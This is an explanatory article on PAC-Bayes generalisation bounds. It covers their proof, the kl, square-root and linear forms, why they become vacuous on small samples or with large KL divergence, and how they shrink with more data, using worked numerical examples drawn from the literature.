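# Why PAC-Bayes generalisation bounds can be vacuous on small samples and shrink slowly, and how they are tightened

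## What does a PAC-Bayes bound guarantee, and how is it proved?

A generalisation bound is an upper limit on how badly a predictor will do on new data, calculated from the data already in hand. PAC-Bayes bounds are generalisation bounds for randomised predictors. The learner produces a probability distribution over many predictors instead of a single predictor, and the bound limits the average error under that distribution. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", a notion from Leslie Valiant. The guarantee is only probable because an unlucky sample can make it fail. "Bayes" refers to the prior and posterior distributions in the bound, which look like those of Bayesian statistics but have to meet much weaker conditions.

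The idea behind PAC-Bayes bounds goes back to *A PAC Analysis of a Bayesian Estimator* (Shawe-Taylor and Williamson, 1997). *Some PAC-Bayesian Theorems* (McAllester, 1998) proved the first bounds to carry the name, and *PAC-Bayesian Model Averaging* (McAllester, 1999) extended them. The aim was to let a learner use prior knowledge, as Bayesians do, with a guarantee that holds even when that knowledge is wrong. Most later work has tried to tighten the bounds. In 2001 John Langford and Matthias Seeger changed how the bound measures error, in 2004 Andreas Maurer reduced a logarithmic term, and in 2007 Olivier Catoni's monograph added a family of bounds that is still among the tightest.

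### The setting

A sample consists of n examples drawn independently from an unknown distribution. An example might be a photograph together with its correct label. A predictor h takes an input and returns an answer, and a loss function scores the answer between 0 (right) and 1 (wrong). The risk R(h) is the expected loss of h on a new example from the same distribution. We can't compute R(h) because we don't know the distribution, but we can compute the empirical risk r(h), which is the average loss of h on the sample.

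If h was fixed before the data arrived, r(h) is a fair estimate of R(h), and a classical result called Hoeffding's inequality puts a margin on it. With probability at least 1 - delta over the draw of the sample,

R(h) ≤ r(h) + sqrt(log(1/delta)/(2n)).

All logarithms here are natural. With n = 1,000 and delta = 0.05, the margin is 3.9 percentage points. This margin does not apply to a learned predictor, because the learner chooses it after seeing the data and may choose one that did well by luck. If 1,000 classifiers answer yes or no by flipping a fair coin, and each is tested on 20 examples, about twenty of them will get fifteen or more right, even though each has a risk of exactly one half.

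One solution is to hold some data back and test the chosen predictor on it. This works well, but the learner can't train on those examples, which is a serious drawback when the sample is small. The other solution is to use a margin wide enough to cover every predictor the learner might have picked. With M candidates, give each one a failure probability of delta/M. By the union bound, the total failure probability is then at most delta, and log(1/delta) in the margin becomes log(M/delta). *User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds* (Alquier, 2021) works through a case with 100 classifiers, 1,000 examples and a lowest empirical risk of 0.26. With delta = 0.05, the chosen classifier's risk is below 0.322 with probability at least 0.95.

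The shares need not be equal. A learner who expects some predictors to do well can give them larger shares, with h getting P(h) × delta and the P(h) summing to one. The margin for h then contains log(1/P(h)) in place of log M. This P is a prior in the PAC-Bayes sense. But van Erven (2014) points out in *PAC-Bayes Mini-tutorial* that the union bound is crude when many candidates have nearly the same loss, because it counts each one separately, and that it fails for continuous families. Under a smooth prior over the weights of a linear classifier, any single weight vector has probability zero, so log(1/P(h)) is infinite. Van Erven describes PAC-Bayes bounds as a "continuous version of the union bound".

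### Prior, posterior and delta

A PAC-Bayes bound limits the risk of a randomised predictor, which draws a predictor h from a distribution Q for each new input and uses h's answer. This risk, R(Q), is the average of R(h) under Q, and the empirical risk, r(Q), is the average of r(h). The bound gives no direct guarantee for any one predictor in the mixture, though Alquier derives variants for a single random draw from Q and, when the loss is convex, for the predictor that averages the answers under Q.

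The prior P is any distribution over predictors that does not depend on the sample, and it need not express anyone's belief. McAllester (2013), in *A PAC-Bayesian Tutorial with A Dropout Bound*, assumes no relationship between the prior and the distribution of the data, so a poorly chosen prior still gives a valid bound, though a loose one. The posterior Q can be any distribution over predictors, and the learner may choose it after seeing the sample. Bayes' rule is one way to get a Q, but Seldin (2026), in *Machine Learning The Science of Selection under Uncertainty*, notes that the posterior with the smallest bound is typically not the Bayesian one.

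With probability at least 1 - delta over the draw of the sample, the inequality holds for all Q simultaneously. Delta limits only the probability of drawing a sample on which the inequality fails for some Q. On any other sample, it holds for every posterior, including one found by trying thousands of candidates and keeping the one with the lowest bound. The prior cannot be chosen this way.

A PAC-Bayes bound gets looser as the posterior Q moves away from the prior P, as measured by the Kullback-Leibler divergence KL(Q||P), which is the average under Q of log(q/p). The divergence is large when Q puts most of its weight on predictors to which P gave little probability. For example, suppose there are two predictors, A and B, and the prior gives each probability 1/2. If the posterior is the same as the prior, the divergence is 0. If the posterior puts 0.9 on A and 0.1 on B, the divergence is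 0.9 log(1.8) + 0.1 log(0.2) = 0.37, and if it puts everything on A, the divergence is log 2 = 0.69. If the prior had instead put 0.01 on A and 0.99 on B, the last two posteriors would have divergences of 3.82 and log 100 = 4.61.

Spreading the posterior Q over several good predictors reduces its divergence from the prior P. With 100 predictors and a uniform prior, KL(Q||P) is log 100 = 4.61 if Q sits on one predictor, but only log 10 = 2.30 if Q is spread evenly over ten equally good ones. In continuous families, the divergence can be finite even where log(1/P(h)) is infinite. If P is a Gaussian of unit variance around zero and Q is the same Gaussian moved to a weight vector w, then KL(Q||P) is half the squared length of w. Seldin compares PAC-Bayes to a restaurant where customers pay on the way out for the dishes they took, and older theories to one that charges a single price at the door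 for the whole menu.

### The proof

*How Tight Can PAC-Bayes be in the Small Data Regime?* (Foong, Bruinsma and colleagues, 2021) sets out a general proof that yields many of the known bounds. The proof is due to Pascal Germain, Luc Bégin and their co-authors. It starts from a comparison function Δ(r, R), which can be any convex function that measures the gap between an empirical risk r and a true risk R. The important case is kl(q, p) = q log(q/p) + (1 - q) log((1 - q)/(1 - p)), the KL divergence between two Bernoulli distributions with error probabilities q and p. The proof bounds n × Δ(r(Q), R(Q)) in four steps, each of which can loosen the bound.

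**Jensen's inequality.** Because Δ is convex, the gap between two averages is at most the average of the gaps:

n Δ(r(Q), R(Q)) ≤ average under Q of n Δ(r(h), R(h)).

The two sides are equal when Q puts all its mass on one predictor. They can differ a lot when errors in opposite directions cancel. For example, if predictor A has empirical risk 0.1 and risk 0.2, and predictor B has the reverse, an even mixture has empirical risk and risk both equal to 0.15. The kl gap of the mixture is then 0, while the average of the two predictors' kl gaps is about 0.04.

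**Change of measure.** The right-hand side is an average under Q, and Q may depend on the sample in any way at all, which makes it awkward to analyse. The Donsker-Varadhan inequality swaps it for an average under P. For any function f of the predictor,

average under Q of f ≤ KL(Q||P) + log(average under P of exp(f)).

To derive this, we write f as log(q/p) + log(exp(f) × p/q) and average both terms under Q. The first term averages to KL(Q||P). Because the average of a logarithm is at most the logarithm of the average, the second term averages to at most the logarithm of the average of exp(f) × p/q under Q. That average equals the average of exp(f) under P.

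The two sides are equal only when the posterior density is proportional to p × exp(f). In the example with A and B, with prior 1/2 each, let f be 2 on A and 0 on B. The posterior that gives equality then puts about 0.88 on A. With 0.9 on A, the left side is 1.800 and the right side is 1.802. With everything on B, the left side is 0 and the right side is 2.13. In the PAC-Bayes proof, f is n Δ(r(h), R(h)), so equality would need a posterior that favours predictors whose empirical and true risks differ most, as measured by Δ. A learner instead favours predictors with low empirical risk. These are only partly the same predictors, so this step usually makes the bound looser.

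**Markov's inequality.** Let Z be the remaining term, the average under P of exp(n Δ(r(h), R(h))). Z depends on the sample but not on Q. Since the change of measure holds on every sample, a single high-probability bound on Z covers every posterior at once. By Markov's inequality, a non-negative random quantity exceeds its expected value divided by delta with probability at most delta. So, with probability at least 1 - delta, log Z is at most log(expected Z) + log(1/delta).

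Maurer (2004), in *A Note on the PAC Bayesian Theorem*, calls the use of Markov's inequality the loosest step of the proof. The inequality is exact only for a quantity that is always either zero or one particular large value, and with the kl function Z never falls below 1. However, the resulting slack enters the bound only through a logarithm. Lowering delta from 0.05 to 0.001 adds only 3.9 to a sum that the bound then divides by n.

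We still need to bound the expected value of Z without knowing the distribution of the data. Because the prior P does not depend on the sample, we can swap the order of averaging, first averaging over samples for a fixed h and then averaging over P. If P had been chosen using the same data, this swap would be invalid and the proof would fail. For a fixed h with losses of 0 or 1, the number of errors k in the sample follows a binomial distribution, so the average over samples becomes an explicit sum over k.

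With kl as the comparison function, the factor R(h)^k × (1 - R(h))^(n-k) in the probability of k errors cancels with the same factor in the denominator of the exponential. This leaves the sum over k of (n choose k) × (k/n)^k × (1 - k/n)^(n-k), which is the same for every predictor with a risk strictly between 0 and 1. For n = 2 it is 1 + 1/2 + 1 = 2.5. Maurer proved that the sum lies between sqrt(n) and 2 sqrt(n), apart from a few very small n that others have checked numerically, and that losses strictly between 0 and 1 can only lower the moment. Earlier versions of the bound had log(2n) where his has log(2 sqrt(n)). At n = 10,000, this change reduces the failure probability from 1 in 100 to below 1 in 10,000 for the same numerical value of the bound. Because the sum is at least sqrt(n), a more precise estimate of it can't remove the logarithm. For most other comparison functions the sum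 depends on R(h), and the general proof takes the worst case, which makes the bound slightly looser.

### Three forms of the bound

Putting the steps together with kl gives the **PAC-Bayes-kl bound**. With probability at least 1 - delta, for all Q,

kl(r(Q), R(Q)) ≤ [KL(Q||P) + log(2 sqrt(n)/delta)]/n.

If Q = P, the divergence is zero and the bound is nearly the ordinary guarantee for a predictor fixed in advance, with log(2 sqrt(n)) as the only extra term.

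To turn the inequality's limit on a kl value into a limit on the risk, we hold r(Q) fixed and find the largest p for which kl(r(Q), p) does not exceed the right-hand side. There is no formula for this p, but it can be found by bisection, because kl(q, p) is zero at p = q and rises steadily as p grows beyond q. Suppose n = 1,000, r(Q) = 0.05, KL(Q||P) = 5 and delta = 0.05. The right-hand side is (5 + 7.14)/1,000 = 0.01214. At p = 0.090 the kl value is 0.01148, which is below the right-hand side, and at p = 0.092 it is 0.01247, which is above it. The two sides are equal at about p = 0.0914, so the risk is at most about 9.1%.

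The **square-root bound** avoids the search. It uses Pinsker's inequality, kl(q, p) ≥ 2(q - p)^2, and solves for the risk:

R(Q) ≤ r(Q) + sqrt([KL(Q||P) + log(2 sqrt(n)/delta)]/(2n)).

The square-root form is easier to read than the kl form but never tighter. In the example it gives 12.8%. Pinsker's inequality is nearly exact for error rates close to one half but loose for small ones, where kl grows much faster than the inequality's quadratic lower bound. If the empirical risk in the example were zero, the kl form would give 1.2% and the square-root form 7.8%. McAllester's early bounds had the square-root form, with slightly larger constants.

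The **linear bound** has a parameter beta between 0 and 1:

R(Q) ≤ (1/beta) × r(Q) + [KL(Q||P) + log(1/delta)]/[2 beta (1 - beta) n].

Dziugaite, Hsu and colleagues (2020) state the bound in this form in *On the Role of Data in PAC-Bayes Bounds*. It is the bound in McAllester's 2013 tutorial, with beta written for 1 - 1/(2 lambda). The proof uses Catoni's comparison function, -log(1 - p(1 - exp(-c))) - cq, where c is a positive constant. For losses of 0 or 1, its moment is exactly 1 whatever the risk, so the bound has no log(2 sqrt(n)) term. Loosening this bound to a straight line, with c = 2(1 - beta), gives the linear form. Because the divergence enters linearly, the best posterior has an explicit density, proportional to the prior density times exp(-2(1 - beta) n r(h)).

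However, one must choose beta before seeing the sample. McAllester suggests fixing k values of beta beforehand, replacing log(1/delta) with log(k/delta), and using whichever value gives the tightest bound. In the same example, with n = 1,000, the forms compare as follows.

| Bound | Limit on the risk |
|---|---|
| PAC-Bayes-kl | 9.1% |
| Square-root | 12.8% |
| Linear, beta = 0.8 fixed beforehand | 8.7% |
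| Linear, beta = 0.5 fixed beforehand | 11.6% |
| Linear, best of nine values (0.1 to 0.9) | 9.4% |

The linear form gives a tighter bound than the kl form here if beta happens to be chosen well, but correcting for a search over nine values of beta makes it slightly looser than the kl form. If beta stays fixed, the linear bound also doesn't approach the empirical risk as n grows. With beta = 0.8 and an empirical risk of 5%, its first term is 6.25% for any n. The linear form's main advantage is that KL(Q||P) appears outside any root or inverse, which makes it by far the easiest of the three forms to analyse when choosing a prior.

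All three forms of the bound divide KL(Q||P) by n, and nothing in the proof limits how large KL(Q||P) can be. When it is large compared with n, the upper limit on the risk can exceed 100%, which leaves the bound true but vacuous.

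## When is a bound vacuous, and which term is to blame?

In the strict sense, a bound on an error rate is vacuous if it is 1 or more, because no predictor can be wrong more than 100% of the time. Alquier uses the word this way, and so does *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025), a study of bounds for the instructions people write for language models. Such a bound isn't evidence that the predictor is bad, because it holds for any predictor, whatever the data.

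A bound below 1 can also be useless. With two equally common classes, random guessing is wrong half the time, so a bound of 0.7 does not rule out that the learner did worse than chance. With ten equally common classes, random guessing is wrong 90% of the time, so the same bound is informative. If the classes are not equally common, the error rate to beat is that of always guessing the most common class. For example, if 95% of emails are legitimate, labelling every email legitimate is wrong only 5% of the time, so a bound of 0.2 does not show that a spam filter has learned anything.

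Finally, a bound can beat guessing and still be far above the predictor's test error. In *Generalization bounds for deep learning*, Valle-Pérez and Louis (2020) say that a bound should be below 100% and, beyond that, as close as possible to the true error, which they call "tight". There is no agreed threshold for calling a bound tight. For neural networks, *Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways you could be wrong* (2026) describes the best available bounds as much weaker than the estimates people get by splitting their data into training and test sets.

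### Testing the two forms

The square-root bound is the form that *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?* (2026) presents as typical. To find out when it reaches 1, we subtract the empirical risk from both sides, square, and multiply by 2n. The bound is vacuous exactly when

KL(Q||P) + log(2 sqrt(n)/delta) ≥ 2n(1 - r(Q))^2.

With zero empirical risk the right-hand side is 2n, so the bound becomes vacuous once the divergence and the log term together reach two units per example. To compare the bound with a coin flip, we replace the 1 in the bracket with 0.5, which lowers the limit to half a unit per example.

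The PAC-Bayes-kl bound needs a different test because it never exceeds 1. The quantity kl(q, p) contains the term (1 - q) log((1 - q)/(1 - p)), which grows without limit as p approaches 1. So however large the right-hand side of the bound is, some p below 1 already matches it, and that p is the limit on the risk. (The exception is an empirical risk of exactly 1.) When the empirical risk is zero, kl(0, p) is just -log(1 - p), and the bound has an explicit formula:

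R(Q) ≤ 1 - exp(-[KL(Q||P) + log(2 sqrt(n)/delta)]/n).

A right-hand side of 6.2 in the original inequality gives a limit of 0.998. This is below 1 and worthless, so a kl bound that is "non-vacuous" in the strict sense has passed no test at all, and we have to compare it with guessing. If guessing has error g, and the empirical risk is below g, the kl bound fails to beat guessing when

KL(Q||P) + log(2 sqrt(n)/delta) ≥ n kl(r(Q), g).

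The table gives each bound's allowance per example, which is the largest value that the sum of the divergence and the log term, divided by n, can take before the bound reaches the threshold.

| Empirical risk | Square-root bound reaches 1 | Square-root bound reaches 0.5 | kl bound reaches 0.5 | kl bound reaches 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 2.30 |
| 0.1 | 1.62 | 0.32 | 0.37 | 1.76 |
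| 0.3 | 0.98 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 1.03 |

The allowance is much smaller for a two-class problem than for a ten-class one, and it falls quickly as training error rises. A binary classifier with 30% training error has an allowance of only 0.08 per example, about an eighth of that for a binary classifier with no training errors.

### A million binary weights

Alquier's example of a vacuous bound is a small neural network that sorts greyscale images of 100 by 100 pixels into two classes. It has one hidden layer of 100 units, and every weight is either -1 or +1. That makes 100 × 10,000 + 100 = 1,000,100 weights and 2^1,000,100 possible networks. With a uniform prior, a posterior that sits on a single network has a divergence of 1,000,100 × log 2, or about 693,216. Suppose this network classifies all 10,000 training images correctly. At delta = 0.05, Alquier's bound for a finite set of predictors is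 then

sqrt((693,216 + 3)/20,000) = 5.9,

although his text prints 13.58 for the same expression. An error rate of at most 590% is vacuous by any standard. With a million images the bound falls to 0.59, which is below 1 and still worse than a coin flip. It takes about 347,000 images to bring the bound under 1, and about 1.39 million to bring it under one half.

The kl form does better, but not by enough to help. At 10,000 images the bound is below 1 by less than 10^-30, and at a million images it is 0.50004, almost exactly a coin flip. With zero empirical risk, the kl bound falls below one half only when the divergence and the log term add up to less than n log 2, or one bit per training example. This network's divergence is one bit per weight, and even with a million images it has 100 more weights than images. The limit makes sense because a family of 2^n predictors can be large enough to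 match any list of n binary labels, including random ones, in which case a perfect score on the sample is no sign that the learner found a pattern.

Much smaller objects, such as prompts, have the same problem when the sample is small. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* points out that the number of possible prompts is the vocabulary size raised to the power of the prompt's length. For prompts of 20 tokens (the word fragments in which language models read text) from a vocabulary of 50,000, choosing a single prompt under a uniform prior gives a KL term of 20 × log 50,000 ≈ 216. With 100 labelled examples, no training errors and delta = 0.05, the square-root bound is 1.05 and the kl bound is 0.89.

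### The divergence between two Gaussians

Most models have real-valued weights, and the usual choice is a Gaussian for both prior and posterior. Let the prior have mean 0 and standard deviation σ in each of d directions, and let the posterior have mean m and standard deviation s in each. Alquier gives the divergence as

KL(Q||P) = |m|^2/(2σ^2) + (d/2) × [s^2/σ^2 - 1 + log(σ^2/s^2)].

The distance part, |m|^2/(2σ^2), comes from moving the centre. As before, it is half the squared length of the move, but the length is now measured in prior standard deviations. The width part comes from changing the spread. It is zero when s = σ, and otherwise it is proportional to d, the number of weights.

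For example, suppose d = 100, the posterior is a tenth as wide as the prior, and their means are equal. The distance part is zero and the width part is 50 × (0.01 - 1 + 4.605) = 181. The mean would have to move 19 prior standard deviations for the distance part to be this large. So even if the prior is centred on exactly the right weights, the divergence is still 181, because the posterior is narrower than the prior. The table shows the resulting bounds for zero empirical risk and delta = 0.05. The last column gives the kl bound with the divergence set to zero.

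| n | KL/n | Log term/n | Square-root bound | kl bound | kl bound if KL were 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 6.03 | 0.180 | 1.76 | 0.998 | 0.164 |
| 200 | 0.904 | 0.032 | 0.68 | 0.61 | 0.031 |
| 2,000 | 0.090 | 0.0037 | 0.22 | 0.090 | 0.0037 |
| 20,000 | 0.0090 | 0.0004 | 0.069 | 0.0094 | 0.0004 |

The square-root bound drops below 1 at 94 examples and below one half at 375, while the kl bound drops below one half at 271. By 20,000 examples the square-root bound is seven times larger than the kl bound, because Pinsker's inequality is loose at zero empirical risk. The later rows of the table also look better than they would in practice, because the table holds the divergence at 181 and the divergence usually grows with n.

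Because the width part of the divergence is so large, a learner can often lower the bound by using a wider posterior. If the posterior is half as wide as the prior instead of a tenth as wide, the divergence drops from 181 to 32. The extra noise in the weights will cause some training errors, but even if it raises the empirical risk from 0 to 10%, the kl bound at n = 200 falls from 61% to 37%.

Narrowing the posterior instead makes the divergence grow without limit. *Block-Sample MAC-Bayes Generalization Bounds* (2026) shows that for many learners no prior can prevent this. The argument applies to a deterministic learner whose output is continuously distributed over samples, so that any particular predictor has probability zero. A prior can give positive probability to at most countably many predictors, and the learner returns one of these with probability zero. The divergence is therefore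 infinite on almost every sample, and the bound is vacuous at any n. This is why people add noise to an ordinary trained network's weights before computing a PAC-Bayes bound for it.

### Finding the term at fault

To find out why a bound is too high, we can first list its empirical risk, KL/n, and the log term divided by n. Setting the divergence to zero then gives a floor, which is the bound that a perfect prior would have produced with the same training errors. If the floor is too high, no prior will help, and the cause is the empirical risk, the sample size or the form of the bound. At n = 30, even with no training errors, the floor is 16% for the kl form and 30% for the square-root form. Part of that floor comes from the log(2 sqrt(n)) term, which other comparison functions can reduce. If the floor is low but the bound is high, the cause is the divergence.

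Ujváry (2023), in the Cambridge master's dissertation *Optimal PAC-Bayes Bounds and their Variational Approximations*, quotes a result from Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues. They trained a network with 1.2 million weights on MNIST, a standard set of 60,000 handwritten digits, using a prior that did not depend on the data. The empirical risk was 9.5%, KL/n was 0.138 and the kl bound was 31.6%. With ten classes this easily beats guessing, but it is more than three times the test error of 9.2%. The divergence accounts for nearly all of the excess, because the log term is only about 0.00015 per example and the bound would be about 10% if the divergence were zero. Switching to the square-root bound would not help, as it is 35.8%.

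A small KL/n can loosen the bound considerably when there are training errors. A value of 0.02 adds 2 percentage points to the kl bound when the empirical risk is zero, 7 when it is 10%, and almost 10 when it is 30%. Cutting the training error therefore lowers the bound by more than the cut itself, provided that the divergence does not change.

When the divergence is the problem, it helps to divide it by the number of weights. In the MNIST case the divergence is 0.138 × 60,000 = 8,300, or about 0.007 per weight, compared with 1.8 per weight in the Gaussian table. If this network's posterior determined each weight as precisely as the posterior in the table did, KL/n would be 36. The bound is informative only because the posterior leaves most weights nearly as uncertain as the prior did.

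### Is the prior good enough?

A large divergence can mean that the prior was poor, or that the prior was fine and the learner chose a posterior further from it than necessary. Picard-Weibel, Clerico and colleagues (2025) proved in *How good is PAC-Bayes at explaining generalisation?* that for most PAC-Bayes bounds, including the kl form, the lowest value any posterior can reach depends only on how the empirical risk is distributed under the prior. In principle, one could therefore judge the prior alone by drawing many predictors from it and plotting a histogram of their empirical risks. The number of weights and the type of model affect the best possible bound only through this distribution.

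The guarantee depends on how much of the histogram's mass is near the low end, so the average can be misleading. Picard-Weibel and colleagues compare two priors at n = 500 and delta = 0.05, using a linear bound due to Catoni. One prior is split evenly between a perfect predictor and one that is wrong half the time, so its average empirical risk is 25%. The other puts all its mass on a single predictor with an empirical risk of 10%. The first prior gives a guarantee of 6.2% and the second gives 15.5%, because the first lets the posterior move to the perfect predictor with a KL divergence of only log 2.

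The divergence is easy to calculate for a posterior made by discarding every predictor in the prior whose empirical risk is above some cut-off and rescaling the rest. If the remaining predictors had prior probability a, the divergence is exactly log(1/a). When the prior fits the n binary labels no better than it would fit coin flips, a fraction 2^-n of its predictors fit them all, so the divergence is n log 2 and the kl bound is just above one half. A lower bound requires a prior that gives more probability to predictors that fit the real labels than to predictors that fit random ones. The million-weight network may therefore have a better bound than 5.9 if many of its weight settings fit the training images, because the learner could spread the posterior over all of them. Finding out would require estimating how many such settings there are.

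Picard-Weibel and colleagues calculated that, to certify an error of 1.5% on MNIST from 60,000 digits with delta = 0.035, Catoni's bound needs a prior that gives more than 5.3 × 10^-12 of its mass to predictors with a training error below 1.65%. A model that guesses each digit at random has a chance below 10^-50,000 of reaching that training error. Even if the prior's predictors already sort the images into 20 pure clusters and only the cluster labels are random, the mass is 1.9 × 10^-20, which is more than a hundred million times too small.

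The prior mass required here is specific to Catoni's bound, which is not the tightest. A tighter bound would require less. However good the prior is, Catoni's bound can never certify an error below sqrt(log(1/delta)/(2n)), which is 22% at n = 30 and delta = 0.05.

### Is the posterior good enough?

The remaining possible cause of a vacuous bound is the choice of posterior. Most bounds for neural networks use a Gaussian posterior that treats the weights as independent of one another, because its divergence has a simple formula. Ujváry's dissertation estimates the bound at the posterior that minimises it, to measure how much this choice loosens the bound.

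One version of the linear bound holds for all beta at once and has log(2 sqrt(n)/delta) as its log term. Ujváry fixed beta at 0.5 in this version. The bound is then smallest for the Gibbs posterior Q, whose density is proportional to p(h) × exp(-n r(h)). For any other posterior G, the bound exceeds this minimum by exactly 2 KL(G||Q)/n, so using a Gaussian for convenience loosens the bound substantially only if the Gaussian is far from Q. The density of Q is known only up to a constant, and its divergence from the prior takes some work to compute.

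Ujváry drew samples with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which treats the current weights as the position of a particle. Each round gives the particle a random push, follows its motion over a landscape whose valleys are the regions of high density, and accepts or rejects its final position. After many rounds, the accepted positions behave like draws from the target distribution.

The samples give r(Q) directly. The divergence can be computed from log(q/p) = -n r(h) - log Z, where Z is the average of exp(-n r(h)) under the prior. Averaging under Q gives KL(Q||P) = -n r(Q) - log Z. To get log Z, Ujváry used thermodynamic integration, a technique from physics. Let Q_t be the distribution with density proportional to p(h) × exp(-t n r(h)), which moves from the prior at t = 0 to the Gibbs posterior at t = 1. Then -log Z is the area under the curve n r(Q_t) between t = 0 and t = 1. Ujváry sampled at seven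 to thirteen values of t and joined the points with straight lines. Because the curve is convex, the lines lie above it and the method overestimates the divergence. This error can only loosen the bound.

The experiments used small networks, with about 16,000 weights for telling odd digits from even ones and 118,000 for classifying all ten digits. The prior was a Gaussian centred on random weights. The results are for all 60,000 training images, and the kl bounds hold with probability 0.95.

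| Task and posterior | Empirical risk | KL/n | Test error | kl bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Odd or even, Gaussian | 9.6% | 0.0105 | 9.3% | 16.4% |
| Odd or even, Gibbs | 4.0% | 0.0195 | 4.2% | 10.8% |
| Ten digits, Gaussian | 12.4% | 0.0196 | 12.0% | 22.9% |
| Ten digits, Gibbs | 6.5% | 0.0334 | 6.9% | 17.6% |

The Gaussian posterior makes the bound five to six points worse than it needs to be. The Gibbs posterior has nearly twice the divergence, but its bound is better because it makes about half as many errors. However, the Gibbs posterior barely narrows the gap between the bound and the test error, from 7.1 to 6.7 points on the odd-or-even task and from 10.9 to 10.7 on the ten digits. The remaining looseness comes mostly from the prior and the bound itself.

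Part of the looseness comes from sampling. Ujváry kept only one to three thousand nearly independent draws per task and had to allow for the error in averaging over so few. Without this allowance, the risk and divergence in the last row would give a bound of about 15%.

The size of the gap on the ten-digit task is uncertain. The dissertation gives the Gaussian bound as 22.9% in one table and 20.7% in another. *Estimating optimal PAC-Bayes bounds with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo* (Ujváry, Flamich and colleagues, 2023), the workshop paper from the same project, gives 20.7%. The Gibbs figure depends on the assumption used to turn samples into a guarantee. It is 17.6% if the thinned draws are treated as independent, 12.7% with a confidence interval that is exact only for very long runs, and 18.8% under the mildest of the three assumptions. All three Gibbs figures are below both Gaussian figures.

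The estimate has two further problems. The standard diagnostics looked good, but nobody can fully verify that a chain of samples has converged. Also, the Gibbs posterior minimises the linear bound for a smooth stand-in for the error rate, because the sampler needs gradients. On that stand-in loss, the linear bound was higher at the Gibbs posterior than at the Gaussian in two of six set-ups, which could not happen if the calculation were exact. Ujváry suspects that the method considerably overestimated the divergence. If so, the best achievable bounds are lower than the table shows, and using the Gaussian posterior raises the bound by more than five or six points.

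Ujváry also ran each task on half the images. On the odd-or-even task, doubling the sample from 30,000 to 60,000 lowered the estimated Gibbs bound from 13.4% to 10.8%, while the Gaussian bound rose from 16.0% to 16.4%.

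## How fast does the bound shrink as data are added?

All three forms of the bound divide KL(Q||P) by n, so more data should lower them. Yet Ujváry's Gaussian bound on the odd-or-even task rose slightly when the number of images doubled from 30,000 to 60,000. The increase almost certainly came from the search for a new posterior, because keeping the posterior found on 30,000 images and recomputing the bound on 60,000 would have halved KL/n and barely changed the empirical risk. How fast a bound falls therefore depends both on its formula and on how far the posterior moves from the prior as n grows.

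### With the divergence held fixed

If KL(Q||P) stays the same as data are added, the gap between the square-root bound and the empirical risk falls like 1/sqrt(n), apart from a slowly growing logarithm. Halving the gap therefore takes about four times as many examples.

The kl bound can shrink faster. Ilya Tolstikhin and Yevgeny Seldin derived an explicit version of it that shows when. Write B for [KL(Q||P) + log(2 sqrt(n)/delta)]/n. Then

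R(Q) ≤ r(Q) + sqrt(2 r(Q) B) + 2B.

(Alquier prints 2n in place of n in this theorem, but the substitution he describes gives n.) The middle term falls like 1/sqrt(n) and the last like 1/n. When the empirical risk is zero, the middle term disappears and only the 1/n term remains. The table shows how far each bound lies above the empirical risk, in percentage points, for a divergence of 5 and delta = 0.05.

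| n | Square-root bound | Tolstikhin–Seldin, 10% empirical risk | Tolstikhin–Seldin, zero empirical risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 7.8 | 7.4 | 2.4 |
| 10,000 | 2.6 | 1.9 | 0.27 |
| 100,000 | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.029 |

With a hundred times more data, the first column shrinks by a factor of 9 and the last by a factor of 84. In the middle column, the two terms are equal when the number of training errors, n × r(Q), is twice the sum of the divergence and the log term, which is about 24 errors in the first row. A predictor with fewer errors is in the fast regime. If its error rate stays constant as data are added, the number of errors grows and the slow term eventually becomes larger.

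Tolstikhin and Seldin also proved a bound that uses the variance of the losses on the sample. According to *Tighter PAC-Bayes Bounds Through Coin-Betting* (2023), it reaches order 1/n whenever that variance is small enough. This changes little for losses of 0 or 1, because their variance is r(1 - r), which is small only when errors are rare or nearly universal. It can matter a lot for graded losses. For example, a predictor whose loss is exactly 0.3 on every example has zero variance, so its bound can approach 0.3 at order 1/n.

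### Why the divergence grows

The divergence rarely stays fixed as data are added, because the posterior usually needs to become more precise. Alquier considers a model with d real-valued weights, a Gaussian prior of standard deviation σ around zero, and a loss that changes by at most L × x when the weights move a distance x. The average empirical risk under a Gaussian posterior with standard deviation s in each direction is then at most L s sqrt(d) higher than the empirical risk at its centre. If s is fixed, this allowance for noise does not shrink as the sample grows.

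Alquier therefore narrows the posterior as n grows, setting s = σ/sqrt(n). The allowance for noise becomes L σ sqrt(d/n), and the width part of the divergence becomes (d/2) × (log n - 1 + 1/n). For 100 weights, every tenfold increase in n adds about 115 to the divergence. The distance part does not grow if the best weights stay the same, so the gap in the square-root bound is of order sqrt(d log n/n).

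The earlier table for 100 weights used a posterior a tenth as wide as the prior, the width this rule gives at n = 100, so the divergence stayed at 181 throughout. If the posterior had kept narrowing following the rule, the divergence at n = 20,000 would be 445. At zero empirical risk, the kl bound would then be 2.2% instead of 0.94%, and the square-root bound 10.7% instead of 6.9%.

### Numbers and rates

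Alquier distinguishes two kinds of guarantee. An empirical bound contains only quantities the learner can compute, so it gives a number, such as a risk of at most 12% with probability 0.99, but it doesn't show whether a larger sample would improve on 12%. An oracle inequality compares the learner's risk with the smallest risk in the family of predictors. That smallest risk is unknown, so the inequality gives no number for the learner's risk, but it shows how quickly that risk approaches the smallest one as the sample grows.

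One can derive an oracle inequality from an empirical bound. Alquier starts from a bound of Catoni's with a parameter lambda, which the learner must fix beforehand:

R(Q) ≤ r(Q) + lambda/(8n) + [KL(Q||P) + log(1/delta)]/lambda.

A Gibbs posterior again minimises the right-hand side, this time with density proportional to p(h) × exp(-lambda r(h)). Its bound is therefore no higher than the bound of any distribution G chosen without the data. The average of r(G) over samples is R(G). Averaging a version of the bound without the delta term over samples gives, for every such G,

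average risk of the Gibbs posterior ≤ R(G) + lambda/(8n) + KL(G||P)/lambda.

With 1,000 predictors, a uniform prior and lambda = sqrt(8n log 1,000), the learner's error rate is on average at most sqrt(log 1,000/(2n)) above that of the best predictor. At n = 10,000 that is 1.9 percentage points.

### What it costs to tune lambda

A large lambda makes the term lambda/(8n) large, and a small lambda makes the divergence term large. The two terms are equal at lambda = sqrt(8n[KL(Q||P) + log(1/delta)]). This value depends on the posterior, so the learner generally can't know it before seeing the data.

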